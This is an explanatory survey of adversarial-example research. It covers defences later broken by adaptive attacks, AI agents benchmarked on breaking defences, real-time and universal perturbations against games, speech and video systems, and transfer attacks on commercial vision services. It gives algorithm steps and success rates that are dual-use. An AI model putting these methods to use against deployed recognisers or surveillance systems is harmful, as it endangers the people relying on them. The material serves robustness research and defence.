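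PixelDefend cleans the image with a second network before classifying it. The cleaning takes so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. The attack got around this by using the same approximation as in the JPEG example.

Plain adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with their claims. Adding thermometer encoding therefore made the model less robust, although the test by the encoding's inventors had suggested a large improvement.

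There had been a warning sign in the thermometer-encoded network's results. Perturbations computed on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker could have used those transferred perturbations, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack isn't working properly. Carlini and colleagues included this check in a 2019 list for testers. They also recommended confirming that doubling the number of steps doesn't help the attack, and that a very large perturbation reduces the model to guessing. Above all, they asked for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works.

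Researchers took up much of this advice, but the results were still poor. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they say they did not select defences by how the attacks turned out.

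One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, this makes the loss jump about when the image changes slightly. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, attacked it with 20 to 40 gradient steps, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps, averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

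Another of the thirteen defenses was meant to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the logits changed. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary picture of something else, averaging over the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples.

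The number of published defences that later work showed to be ineffective has kept rising, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) put it at more than thirty in *AutoAdvExBench*. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many seemingly reliable models scored significantly lower once researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. The same mistake has turned up in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data, and finds that simple changes to the attack let it recover substantially more.

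Some defences hold up, with limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still works against adaptive attacks, but that it lowers accuracy on clean images, becomes harder to use as models grow and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within a given bound can change the model's answer for a particular input. A better attack can't overturn this lower bound on robustness. However, randomised smoothing, a common certified defence, requires a lot of computation, and its proofs typically cover only perturbations too small for a person to notice.

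Competent people, testing their own defences in good faith, repeatedly overestimated how well they worked. This is not evidence that anyone has attacked these defences in the wild, and most of them were research projects.

### Cheaper attacks on older models

A deployed model may face attacks that nobody had thought of when its designers chose it. Supporters of the research argue that attacks get easier with time, so a test that assumes attackers have only today's expertise soon becomes too lenient.

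There is now some direct evidence for this. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each defence needed careful analysis by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how far AI agents can do the job. An agent receives a research paper on a defence and the accompanying code, and has to produce images that beat the defence. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

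| Attacker | Real research defences broken | Simplified exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest group of agents together | 37% | 87% |

These models are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. But the agent could read and run the code it attacked, which put it in a much easier position than an outsider. Published attacks had also broken some of the defences, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much in the earlier experiments.

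The other half of the argument, that old models stay in service, is harder to support. Cars and security cameras can last for many years, but the manufacturer may replace the model in them several times, and good figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Cheap computation also doesn't help an attacker who can't get a perturbation in front of the camera. The argument is strongest for products that are rarely updated and that an attacker can buy and study.

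### What perturbations show about a model

Perturbations can also be useful when there is no attacker. Goodfellow compares image classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Mangal and colleagues give a similar example with two classifiers. Both recognise a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, but one relies on the ball and gets a picture of a cat wrong as a result. If dogs and tennis balls usually appear together in the test images, ordinary accuracy won't distinguish the two models, but changing the ball while leaving the dog alone would.

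Strong attacks can also help find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas an attack that searches for errors may find it directly. If a strong attack finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by chance.

The research has also produced better training methods. Goodfellow cites virtual adversarial training, which performed best in a thorough comparison of methods for learning from partly labelled data.

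Sceptics can accept all of this and still say that it has little to do with security. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that the topic became popular because one short equation defines it, it requires no knowledge of any application, and the results are funny. There is also evidence that people are vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have only a moment to look, so a model's mistakes don't always prove that it sees differently from people.

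Goodfellow himself was disappointed by the results, which is a more serious problem for the scientific case. He had hoped that a simple solution to the norm-bounded problem would also make models behave sensibly on inputs that are hard to test. Instead, the best results came from training directly on what the test measures, and the models were robust only within the norm bound.

### Doubts inside the field, and current practice

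Rando and colleagues, two of whom helped break the thirteen defences, write that after a decade of work even robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect these problems to be worse for language models because "harmful" output has no formal definition, an attacker can type anything, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than gradient methods do. The strength of manual attacks weakens the case for measuring robustness with gradient attacks, since on a language model they can miss failures that a patient person would find.

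But they still support work on the artificial problem, arguing that if the field can't solve a small, well-defined problem, it has little hope of solving a vague one. They see two good reasons for the work, finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state in each paper which one they are pursuing. Gilmer and colleagues asked for something similar in 2018. By this point the disagreement is more about how researchers should justify the work than whether they should do it.

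White-box testing remains standard in late 2026. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adopt what they call "the established white-box threat model" and argue that the usual tests are still too weak. They mislabelled training images close to the boundary between two classes and trained a model on them with the method of Mądry and colleagues. A small perturbation then restored the correct label for 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned to mislabel, while a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because getting the model to label a mislabelled dog "dog" again is probably easier than getting it to label a dog as something else. The result does suggest that average robustness can hide some inputs on which the model is very easy to attack.

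Some current work assumes an attacker who knows less. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can see only the model's scores. The defence skews those scores to mislead the attacker's search. The tests still include attackers who adapt to the defence.

Defenders of the research can also answer each practical objection. An attacker who is short of time can do most of the computing in advance, for example by preparing a universal perturbation. One who lacks the parameters can use a surrogate model or learn from the target's responses to queries. One who can't access the data between the sensor and the model can mount a physical attack instead.

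## Whether a perturbation can be ready in time

The objection about time combines two problems. The first is that a perturbation may take too long to compute. A camera on a car may deliver 30 frames a second, so if the computation takes ten seconds, the car has processed 300 more frames by the time the perturbation is ready. The second is that the attacker may have to act before the input is complete, which a faster computer doesn't solve. Someone who wants to disrupt a spoken command has to start making noise while the speaker is still talking, without knowing how the sentence will end.

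### How long the standard attacks take

Some of the critics' best evidence on speed comes from Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*. While testing a detector for adversarial images, they measured how many seconds it took, on average, to attack a single image:

| Attack | Handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32, colour) | ImageNet (224 × 224, colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
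| FGSM | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 1.11 | 8.46 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.005 | 1.01 | 16.39 |

A fourth attack needed almost 20 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and ran out of memory on ImageNet. Kantaros and colleagues concluded that such attacks could hardly work against real-time applications like autonomous driving, and that an attacker who also had to get past a detector would need even longer. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The Carlini–Wagner perturbation would be ready about 490 frames late, and even the FGSM perturbation would be about five frames late.

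Attack times depend heavily on the size of the image and the network, so these figures don't rule out a fast attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack took only 5 ms against a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The VisionGuard detector needed 80 ms to check an ImageNet image, so it would also fall behind at 30 frames a second.

It is more useful to measure an attack's speed relative to the model's than in seconds, because the comparison stays valid as hardware improves. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so one gradient step, which needs both, takes roughly three times as long as the model takes to produce an answer on the same hardware. An attacker with the same equipment therefore can't finish even one step per frame if the model only just keeps up with its camera, but can finish a dozen or more if the model needs only a fiftieth of the available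 time.

Many deployed systems have no such deadline. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 35.8% said their application needed real-time results, 11% said it wasn't time-critical at all, and about half gave an answer in between or none. The paper uses these figures to make a point about defences, which also have to run in time.

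The figures are a poor guide to how much time attackers have, because an attacker may have weeks to prepare an input that the system must respond to immediately. A malware scanner, for example, may need to classify a file within milliseconds, but the attacker wrote the file long before. The objection applies only when someone else produces the input and the attacker sees it at about the same time as the model receives it. That is probably true of fewer than 35.8% of the systems in the survey.

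### Universal perturbations

An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation before the input arrives. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the network gives to image x, ξ (xi) is the limit on the size of the perturbation, and P is the probability over natural images. If δ is 0.2, adding v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

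Their algorithm builds v from a set of sample images:

1. Start with v equal to zero.
2. Take the next image and add v to it. If this already changes the label, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across the boundary to another label, and add that change to v.
4. If v is now larger than ξ allows, project it back to the limit.
5. After the last image, count how many labels v changes. Stop if the share is high enough, and otherwise go through the images again.

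The four-input classifier from earlier shows how the changes add up. Suppose two pictures of stop signs score 0.4 and 0.6, and no input may change by more than 0.1. As before, the smallest change that brings the first picture's score to zero is (−0.044, +0.022, −0.067, +0.044). Adding it to the second picture lowers that score to 0.2, so the algorithm adds a further change half as large, and v becomes (−0.067, +0.033, −0.1, +0.067). The second picture now scores zero and the first −0.2. A real program goes slightly past zero to make sure the label flips. No perturbation within the limit can lower a score by more than 0.8, so a third stop sign with a score of 0.9 would keep its label. This is why a universal perturbation works on most inputs but rarely on all of them.

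Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with a limit of 10 brightness levels, and added them to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. Across six networks, this changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, changed more than 30% of one network's labels. These figures differ slightly from error rates because they include images that the network had already mislabeled.

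Most of the perturbed images received one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images, so a shift in one direction moves many different images into the same region. With this algorithm, the attacker can cause a wrong label but cannot choose which one.

Learning to recognise one known perturbation would be a weak defence, because processing the sample images in a different order can produce one that has little in common with it. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave one network extra training on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still changed its labels for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

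Finding a universal perturbation can take a lot of computation, but the attacker can do this offline, and applying it during the attack takes only one addition per pixel. This is a strong answer to the speed problem, as long as the attacker can obtain the model, or a good enough surrogate, in advance.

### Sixty frames a second in Pong

The computer game Pong shows how much difference advance preparation makes. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked software agents that had learned to play by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with the score as a reward. The game produces 60 frames a second, or one every 16.7 ms. One of the agents needed about 0.4 ms to respond, which left the attacker 16.3 ms.

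They compared FGSM with an existing method called OSFW, which averages the gradients from the start of a game and uses the resulting pattern for the rest of that game. They also tested three perturbations that they had computed in advance:

| Attack on the Pong agent | Offline cost | Online cost | Within 16.3 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3 ms | Yes |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s | No |
| OSFW pattern from an earlier game | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |
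| Universal, a separate pattern for each of four frames | 36 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |
| Universal, the same pattern for every frame | 138 s | 0.027 ms | Yes |

OSFW misses the deadline by a factor of more than 300, so the attacker would have to freeze the game while OSFW ran. FGSM meets the deadline easily. It takes about three and a half times as long as the agent's own response, close to the estimated factor of three for a single gradient step. By the same estimate, ten steps of PGD would probably also meet the deadline.

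FGSM fails for a different reason. The agent bases each decision on the last four frames, and FGSM needs all four before it can compute a perturbation for them. By then the first three are already in the agent's memory, unaltered, so an attacker would have to rewrite them there. Tekgul and Marchal rule this out as unrealistic, since anyone who can write to the agent's memory can ruin its play without computing a perturbation. With a pattern prepared in advance, the attacker can alter each frame as it arrives, so the agent stores four perturbed frames.

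To prepare the universal patterns, the attacker records one game and copies the agent's parameters. The attacker keeps only the moments when the agent's estimates of how good each action is differ more than usual, because the choice of action matters most then. The attacker then runs a version of the algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on these moments to build a pattern intended to change the agent's action at least 95% of the time.

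The agent normally won Pong 21–0, the largest possible margin. When no pixel could change by more than 1% of the brightness range, the version with four patterns made it lose 0–21, and the single pattern did almost as well. In most tests across three games and three types of agent, FGSM was the most effective attack and the version with four patterns came second. Giving up the ability to respond to each input therefore weakened the attack only slightly.

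Pong is an easy case because its frames look alike and its games play out in similar ways. Tekgul and Marchal checked this by trying the precomputed OSFW pattern on ImageNet photographs, where it changed at most 30% of labels. The original universal perturbation changed 78% on the same type of network. An attacker therefore needs the preparation that takes more computation when scenes are varied.

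They also attacked simulated walking robots, where the attacker had 7.9 ms. FGSM took about 0.3 ms, and adding a universal pattern took less than 0.03 ms. The paper still treats FGSM's need for access to the robot's memory as a drawback, but these robots act on one observation at a time, so there are no earlier frames to rewrite. If the attacker can delay an observation by a third of a millisecond, the argument from Pong doesn't apply. However, all the attacks needed much larger perturbations to work on the robots, partly because they targeted the network that estimates how well the robot is doing rather than the one that chooses its movements.

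### Defences against prepared patterns

Tekgul and Marchal tested two existing defences, and neither fully countered prepared patterns. One of them, Visual Foresight, predicts the current frame from previous frames and actions. If the agent's assessment of the real frame differs greatly from its assessment of the predicted one, the agent acts on the prediction. In Pong, this restored the agent's perfect score against FGSM, but it only achieved a roughly even game against the universal patterns and made no difference against the precomputed OSFW pattern.

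The other defence trains the agent to keep choosing the same action when its input changes slightly. With perturbations of up to 1% of the brightness range, the agent won every game 21–0. At 2% it lost badly under every attack, but its training had only covered perturbations of about 0.4%. In another game, Freeway, an agent trained with the same method kept nearly all of its normal score at 2%.

Their own detector, AD³, works from the agent's actions and ignores the images. In normal play, the agent's last action is a good predictor of its next one. The detector learns the probability of each action given the previous one from 12 games of Pong, and uses another 24 to measure how much these probabilities normally vary. It raises an alarm if the pattern of actions drifts too far from normal for too long.

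In Pong, the detector caught every attack without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. It was less reliable in Breakout, where the perturbed agent often lost so quickly that there were too few actions to judge. Even in Pong, the detector ignores the first 400 steps because the statistics are still unstable.

An agent that stopped playing when the detector raised an alarm never lost a game of Pong. Stopping is a good remedy when it does no harm, but a car in traffic would need a safer response. Tekgul and Marchal also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could perturb the game less often, although the attack would then do less damage.

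### Preparing a starting point

A universal perturbation uses no information about the particular input, which limits how well it can work. ROOM, the method by Guesmi and colleagues, does some of the work in advance and then adapts the result to the input when it arrives. The attacker has two time budgets, T_off for offline work and T_on for online work. ROOM covers the cases between a standard attack, which has T_off = 0 and unlimited T_on, and a universal perturbation, which has unlimited T_off and T_on = 0.

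Suppose the attacker wants a model to label stop signs as speed limit signs. The offline stage runs an ordinary attack on a set of stop sign pictures and saves the perturbations. It then adds up each perturbation's correlations with all the others and keeps the one with the highest total. When a new stop sign picture arrives, the online stage runs PGD from that saved perturbation instead of from zero, and stops when T_on runs out.

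Starting from a saved pattern saves time because perturbations that turn the same label into the same wrong label tend to resemble each other. After one step of PGD on ImageNet, the network's accuracy was 75% when the attack started from zero and 56% when it started from the saved pattern. After 20 steps it was 0% either way. The saved pattern therefore helps mainly when the attacker has time for only a step or two.

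With perturbations of up to 2.5% of the brightness range, ROOM reached 60% success on ImageNet at 16 images a second, while ordinary PGD reached the same success at 0.625. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, ROOM ran at 200 images a second and PGD at 1.4. Guesmi and colleagues define success as one minus the classifier's accuracy, so the rates may include some images that the classifier would have misclassified without the attack.

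At 16 images a second, ROOM takes 62.5 ms to produce each perturbation, but a camera running at 30 frames a second captures a new frame every 33 ms. ROOM could therefore attack about every second frame, and whether this would be enough depends on how the system combines its outputs across frames. The paper also reports 85% success at 25 frames a second with a somewhat larger perturbation, but doesn't specify which images this figure covers.

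These speeds would be higher on current hardware. Guesmi and colleagues used an Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014, and much faster ones are easy to buy. Doubling the speed would be enough to match the 30-frame camera. But a newer, larger model would also take longer to attack, so a faster processor won't necessarily make the attack fast enough for every system.

ROOM has two other limitations. The attacker must know roughly what the next image will show, because each saved pattern is made for one correct label and one wrong label. This matters little to an attacker interested only in stop signs, but covering every pair of ImageNet labels would take 999,000 patterns. The online stage also needs the image, so unless the attacker can delay the frame by a few dozen milliseconds, the model will process it before the perturbation is ready.

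### Disrupting a word before it ends

With speech, holding the input back is often impossible, since the sound reaches the microphone as soon as the speaker makes it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, put the restriction into a formula. The input is a series of points x(1), x(2), up to x(n), and the perturbation at time t is

r(t) = g(x(1), …, x(t − d − 1)) for t > d + 1, and r(t) = 0 before that

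The function g is the attacker's program, and d is the delay from processing the sound and playing the noise. If time advances in steps of 10 ms and d is one step, the noise at step 50 can depend only on what the attacker heard up to step 48.

The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because waiting to hear more of a word leaves less of it to perturb, and nothing is left once the whole word has been heard. Gong and colleagues try to get around this by continuously updating the attack plan, assuming that the beginning of a word gives some information about the rest.

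Gong and colleagues tested the idea on a system that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go", from recordings about one second long. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each lasting 10 ms, and only had to decide when to play them. A slow search program first looked for the best five moments in each of more than 20,000 complete recordings. It did not need the recogniser's parameters but could query the recogniser without limit. They then trained a neural network to predict those moments from the part of the recording received so far, with a new prediction every 10 ms.

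At the loudest setting, the real-time attack changed the recogniser's answer in 43.5% of cases. The slow search, which had the full recording, succeeded in 90.5%. The real-time attack's success rate fell only slightly, to 42.2%, on recordings that the recogniser had not seen in training.

Most of the drop from 90.5% to 43.5% seems to come from the network's poor imitation of the search, rather than from its lack of access to future audio. On average, the real-time attack played its bursts 0.1135 seconds away from the moments the search had chosen. When the network was given the whole recording first, its predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds. The search's own results also varied from one run to the next. A better imitation might close much of the gap without any extra information about the word.

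The experiment does not show that the attack would work in a room, because Gong and colleagues added the noise directly to the recordings and did not model how sound fades and distorts as it travels through air. The bursts were also audible, though they sounded like the buzzing people are used to hearing from loudspeakers.

### Predicting the perturbation

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) reports much better results on continuous speech. The "attacker" is a person who wants to stop nearby devices from transcribing a private conversation. The program takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of quiet noise, which it plays half a second later.

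The program predicts the noise directly rather than first predicting what the person will say next, which Chiquier and colleagues consider infeasible. During training, a neural network produces noise from past speech, the program adds the noise to the speech that actually came next, and the network adjusts its parameters to make the transcription as bad as possible. Because many different words could follow, the network learns a compromise that works reasonably well against all of them. Training took two days on eight graphics processors, but producing the noise takes only 14 ms.

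PGD took at least 3.13 seconds to compute a perturbation for two seconds of speech, so it would fall further behind the longer the person talked. Chiquier and colleagues nevertheless tested a version that computes its noise from past speech and applies it to later speech, without penalising it for being slow. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken:

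| Noise added to the speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise at the same volume | 12.8% |
| PGD from past speech | 20.5% |
| Predicted noise | 80.2% |
| PGD with the complete recording | 100.9% |

The last figure is above 100% because the transcript contained extra words. The result for PGD from past speech shows the second half of the time objection, since a perturbation that works very well on one piece of speech does little to the next. But the predicted noise recovers most of the lost effect without access to future speech. White noise more than twelve times as loud raised the error rate to only 47.1%.

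All of these rates are for the recogniser the network had trained against. The predicted noise had a much weaker effect on a different recogniser, raising the word error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%. Chiquier and colleagues also report that the method works in real rooms with background noise.

The method works only on speech longer than two and a half seconds, because it needs two seconds of speech as input and its noise begins half a second after that. A one-second command like those in the experiment by Gong and colleagues would be over by then. The delay hardly matters in a conversation. *VSMask* (2023) builds on the same approach to protect people's live speech from voice cloning, and likewise calls PGD impractical for a continuous stream.

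### Video clips with unknown boundaries

A video classifier usually processes a group of frames at a time, which creates a different timing problem. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that identifies actions from 16-frame clips. Even an attacker who knows the model's parameters doesn't know which frame each clip starts on. The right perturbation for a frame depends on where that frame falls in the clip, so a pattern that starts at the wrong moment loses much of its effect.

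Li and colleagues computed ordinary, input-specific perturbations to find out how much a frame's position in a clip matters. When the same frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, its two perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.39.

Their solution is a universal perturbation 16 frames long that works from any starting point. They trained a neural network to generate the perturbation, and during training they moved frames from its end to its beginning, so that the network had to produce a pattern that worked in every rotation. The attacker can then repeat the pattern in a loop without knowing where the clips begin.

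The attack also had to be stealthy. Somebody would notice if a surveillance system suddenly mislabelled everything, so the perturbation had to hide one chosen action without changing how the system labelled the others. A plain universal perturbation hid 84% of clips of the chosen action, applying lipstick, but the model then correctly recognised only 45% of clips of other actions.

| Action to hide | Hidden by the ordinary pattern, averaged over all starting points | Hidden by the rotating pattern |
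|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 68% | 84% |
| Sliding a hand to the right | 52% | 85% |
| Shaking a hand | 58% | 79% |

The ordinary pattern in the table also met the stealth requirement, and it did slightly better than the rotating one when it happened to line up with the clips. With the rotating pattern, the model recognised 88% of the other actions in the lipstick test, compared with about 96% on unperturbed clips. The attack was less stealthy for hand-shaking, perhaps because no other gesture in the collection involves a similar movement.

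Li and colleagues also tried repeating one still pattern on every frame, which removes the alignment problem. This worked about as well on the lipstick and sliding-hand clips, but hid only 71% of the hand-shaking clips. All these versions of the attack need almost no computation while the video is streaming, but they assume that the attacker knows the model and can alter the stream by intercepting it or installing malware.

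### Choosing when to attack

Some attackers don't need to succeed at any particular moment and can wait for an easy input, but in a live stream they have to decide whether to attack each input before the next arrives. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who may perturb only k out of n inputs, because every extra attempt increases the risk of detection.

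The VIRTUAL+ algorithm chooses which inputs in a stream to attack when it has only k attempts. This choice is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each one on the spot. VIRTUAL+ first processes part of the stream without attacking, estimates how well an attack on each input would have worked, and keeps a list of the k highest estimates. It then attacks any input whose estimate beats the lowest on the list, replacing that lowest estimate with the new one, until it has used its k attempts.

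Mladenovic and colleagues proved that when the algorithm chooses two inputs from a long stream, it achieves on average at least 42.7% of the total value that an attacker with perfect foresight would get. For four inputs, the guarantee is 47.7%. Results on real images were far better than these lower bounds.

In the experiments, the attacker had no access to the target model and judged each input by its loss on a surrogate model. When the attacker used FGSM and could choose 1,000 ImageNet images, picking them at random fooled the target 65.0% of the time. Picking them with VIRTUAL+ raised this to 95.8%, close to the 96.2% possible with advance knowledge of the target's losses. The gain was larger for a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, where success rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. That model's average robustness was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would resist an attacker who could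 wait for vulnerable inputs.

Choosing which inputs to attack also helped the weaker attack, FGSM, more than the stronger one, PGD. On ImageNet, it raised PGD's success rate only from 73.8% to 76.4%, well below FGSM's 95.8%. Mladenovic and colleagues found that PGD more often produced perturbations that worked very well on the surrogate but failed on the target, which led the algorithm to choose the wrong inputs. An attacker who is short of time may therefore lose nothing by using FGSM, the faster method.

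An attacker who waits must still work quickly, because VIRTUAL+ computes a perturbation for every input before deciding whether to use it and so has to keep up with the stream. Someone who must fool a door camera as they walk past it can't wait, so they need a perturbation that is ready beforehand.

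## Whether the attacker needs the model's parameters

Many attacks run fast enough only because the attacker prepares them in advance, which usually requires access to the model. The attacker in the Pong experiments, for example, copied the agent's parameters before playing. Critics point out that a company can keep its parameters on its own servers. How much this protects the company depends on how many models outsiders can obtain and how much weaker attacks are without one.

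### What outsiders can reach

The best figures on access come from the survey in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The researchers recruited its 271 respondents in 2023, mostly through LinkedIn and online communities, and did not pay them. The questionnaire was anonymous and had 43 questions, and the researchers asked anyone with several projects to answer for just one. Respondents could describe each part of their system as accessible to third parties, under access control or not accessible.

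| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, gave third parties both the parameters and a way to submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires. Critics are therefore right that few outsiders could carry out this standard laboratory attack. But 34.6% of the systems met the conditions for black-box evasion, which doesn't require the parameters.

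Seventy respondents left some questions blank, and a quarter skipped at least one of the main questions about access. The percentages include these people in the total, so excluding them would raise the shares by at most about a third. The researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees, so a model that any paying customer can open might count as closed. On the other hand, only 51.7% of respondents had models in production, and some of the rest may have been describing systems that no outsider could reach yet.

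The researchers found no significant link between the access a company allowed to its models and the respondent's knowledge of security. They suggest the business model or the application may matter more. If so, many companies keep their models closed for reasons unrelated to evasion, and might open them for other such reasons.

Practitioners often make the critics' argument too. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that people who considered an attack irrelevant often said that the way they used the model made it infeasible. On evasion, 54 written replies explained why it mattered and 49 explained why it didn't. Only 28.7% of the respondents reported any knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so their judgement is weak evidence about what an expert attacker could do.

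### Five levels of knowledge

In the RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, where it classified 73% of unaltered images correctly, and attacked it with FGSM. An attacker without the parameters had to train a surrogate and use it to compute the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture would guess it wrong.

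| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker reduced the network's accuracy to not much above the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes. When Zhang and colleagues blurred this attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

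The experiment tested one attack on one small, undefended network, and the attacker could alter every pixel directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the attacker's surrogate may have ended up very similar to the target. A military system trained on unusual images could be much harder to imitate. The researchers recommend that the department repeat the test on its own models, and they advise secrecy even though it hindered the attacker only slightly in this experiment.

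They also tested a defence for an owner who learns that someone has stolen the parameters. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. After a theft, the owner replaces that model with one of the others, so the attacker has a surrogate instead of an exact copy.

The defence did more harm than good in the test. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under a black-box attack was 10% to 12%. A single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate under the same attack, and 8% accurate when the attacker had its parameters. The defence therefore lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points while the parameters are secret, and raises it by 2 to 4 points after they are stolen. Training the replacement on all the data would avoid the loss before a theft, but an attacker who knew the data and the architecture still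 reduced accuracy to 10%.

Scrambling the pixels in a secret order before classification worked better, making the attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, as long as they couldn't reproduce the scrambling. But it also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, because this kind of network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The secret order resembles the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle, except that changing it would probably mean retraining the network.

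### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker without the parameters can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, or use those outputs to train a copy. Using an existing surrogate requires no contact with the target before the attack.

The four-input classifier shows why a surrogate doesn't have to match the target exactly, but mainly in the signs of the largest weights. The classifier's weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and it gives the picture of a stop sign a score of 0.4. If the attacker's surrogate has the right sign for every weight except the second, FGSM on the surrogate moves x₂ the wrong way. The target's score then falls by 0.6 instead of 0.8, to −0.2, so the attack still works. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for only the third weight, the score falls only to 0.2 and the classifier still recognises the stop sign.

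Commercial models can differ from a surrogate in architecture, training data and list of labels. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer against the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained their surrogates on about 500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, as an attacker with little money could also do. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training and attack, each on the same 200 images.

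The services return several labels at once and use their own vocabularies. Amazon's, for example, labelled one picture of a baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in that order. To score the answers, Mao and colleagues therefore decided by hand which labels counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels with low confidence.

| Service | Altered images misclassified, on average | Altered images given the same wrong label as on the surrogate, on average |
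|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 10% |
| Baidu | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 7% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 6% | 10% |

An image can count in both columns if the service returns both the right label and the wrong one, which is how Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first. The first column may also include images that the service would have mislabeled without any perturbation. In a separate test on photographs of faces, three of the services labeled women as men, or men as women, in 3% to 12% of cases. Mao and colleagues advise against using the results to rank the services, because other images could change the order.

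These averages are for an attacker who picks a combination at random. Single-step attacks did better than iterative ones, and FGSM caused a misclassification rate about 7 points higher than a universal perturbation did. This agrees with the experiments on online attacks, where PGD's perturbations more often worked on the surrogate but failed on the target.

Contrary to other advice from laboratory studies, simpler surrogates were not reliably better and no architecture was best overall, so an attacker can't easily tell beforehand which surrogate to use. A success rate of 23% may be enough for a spammer with thousands of images to post, but it is poor for someone with one chance to get past a camera.

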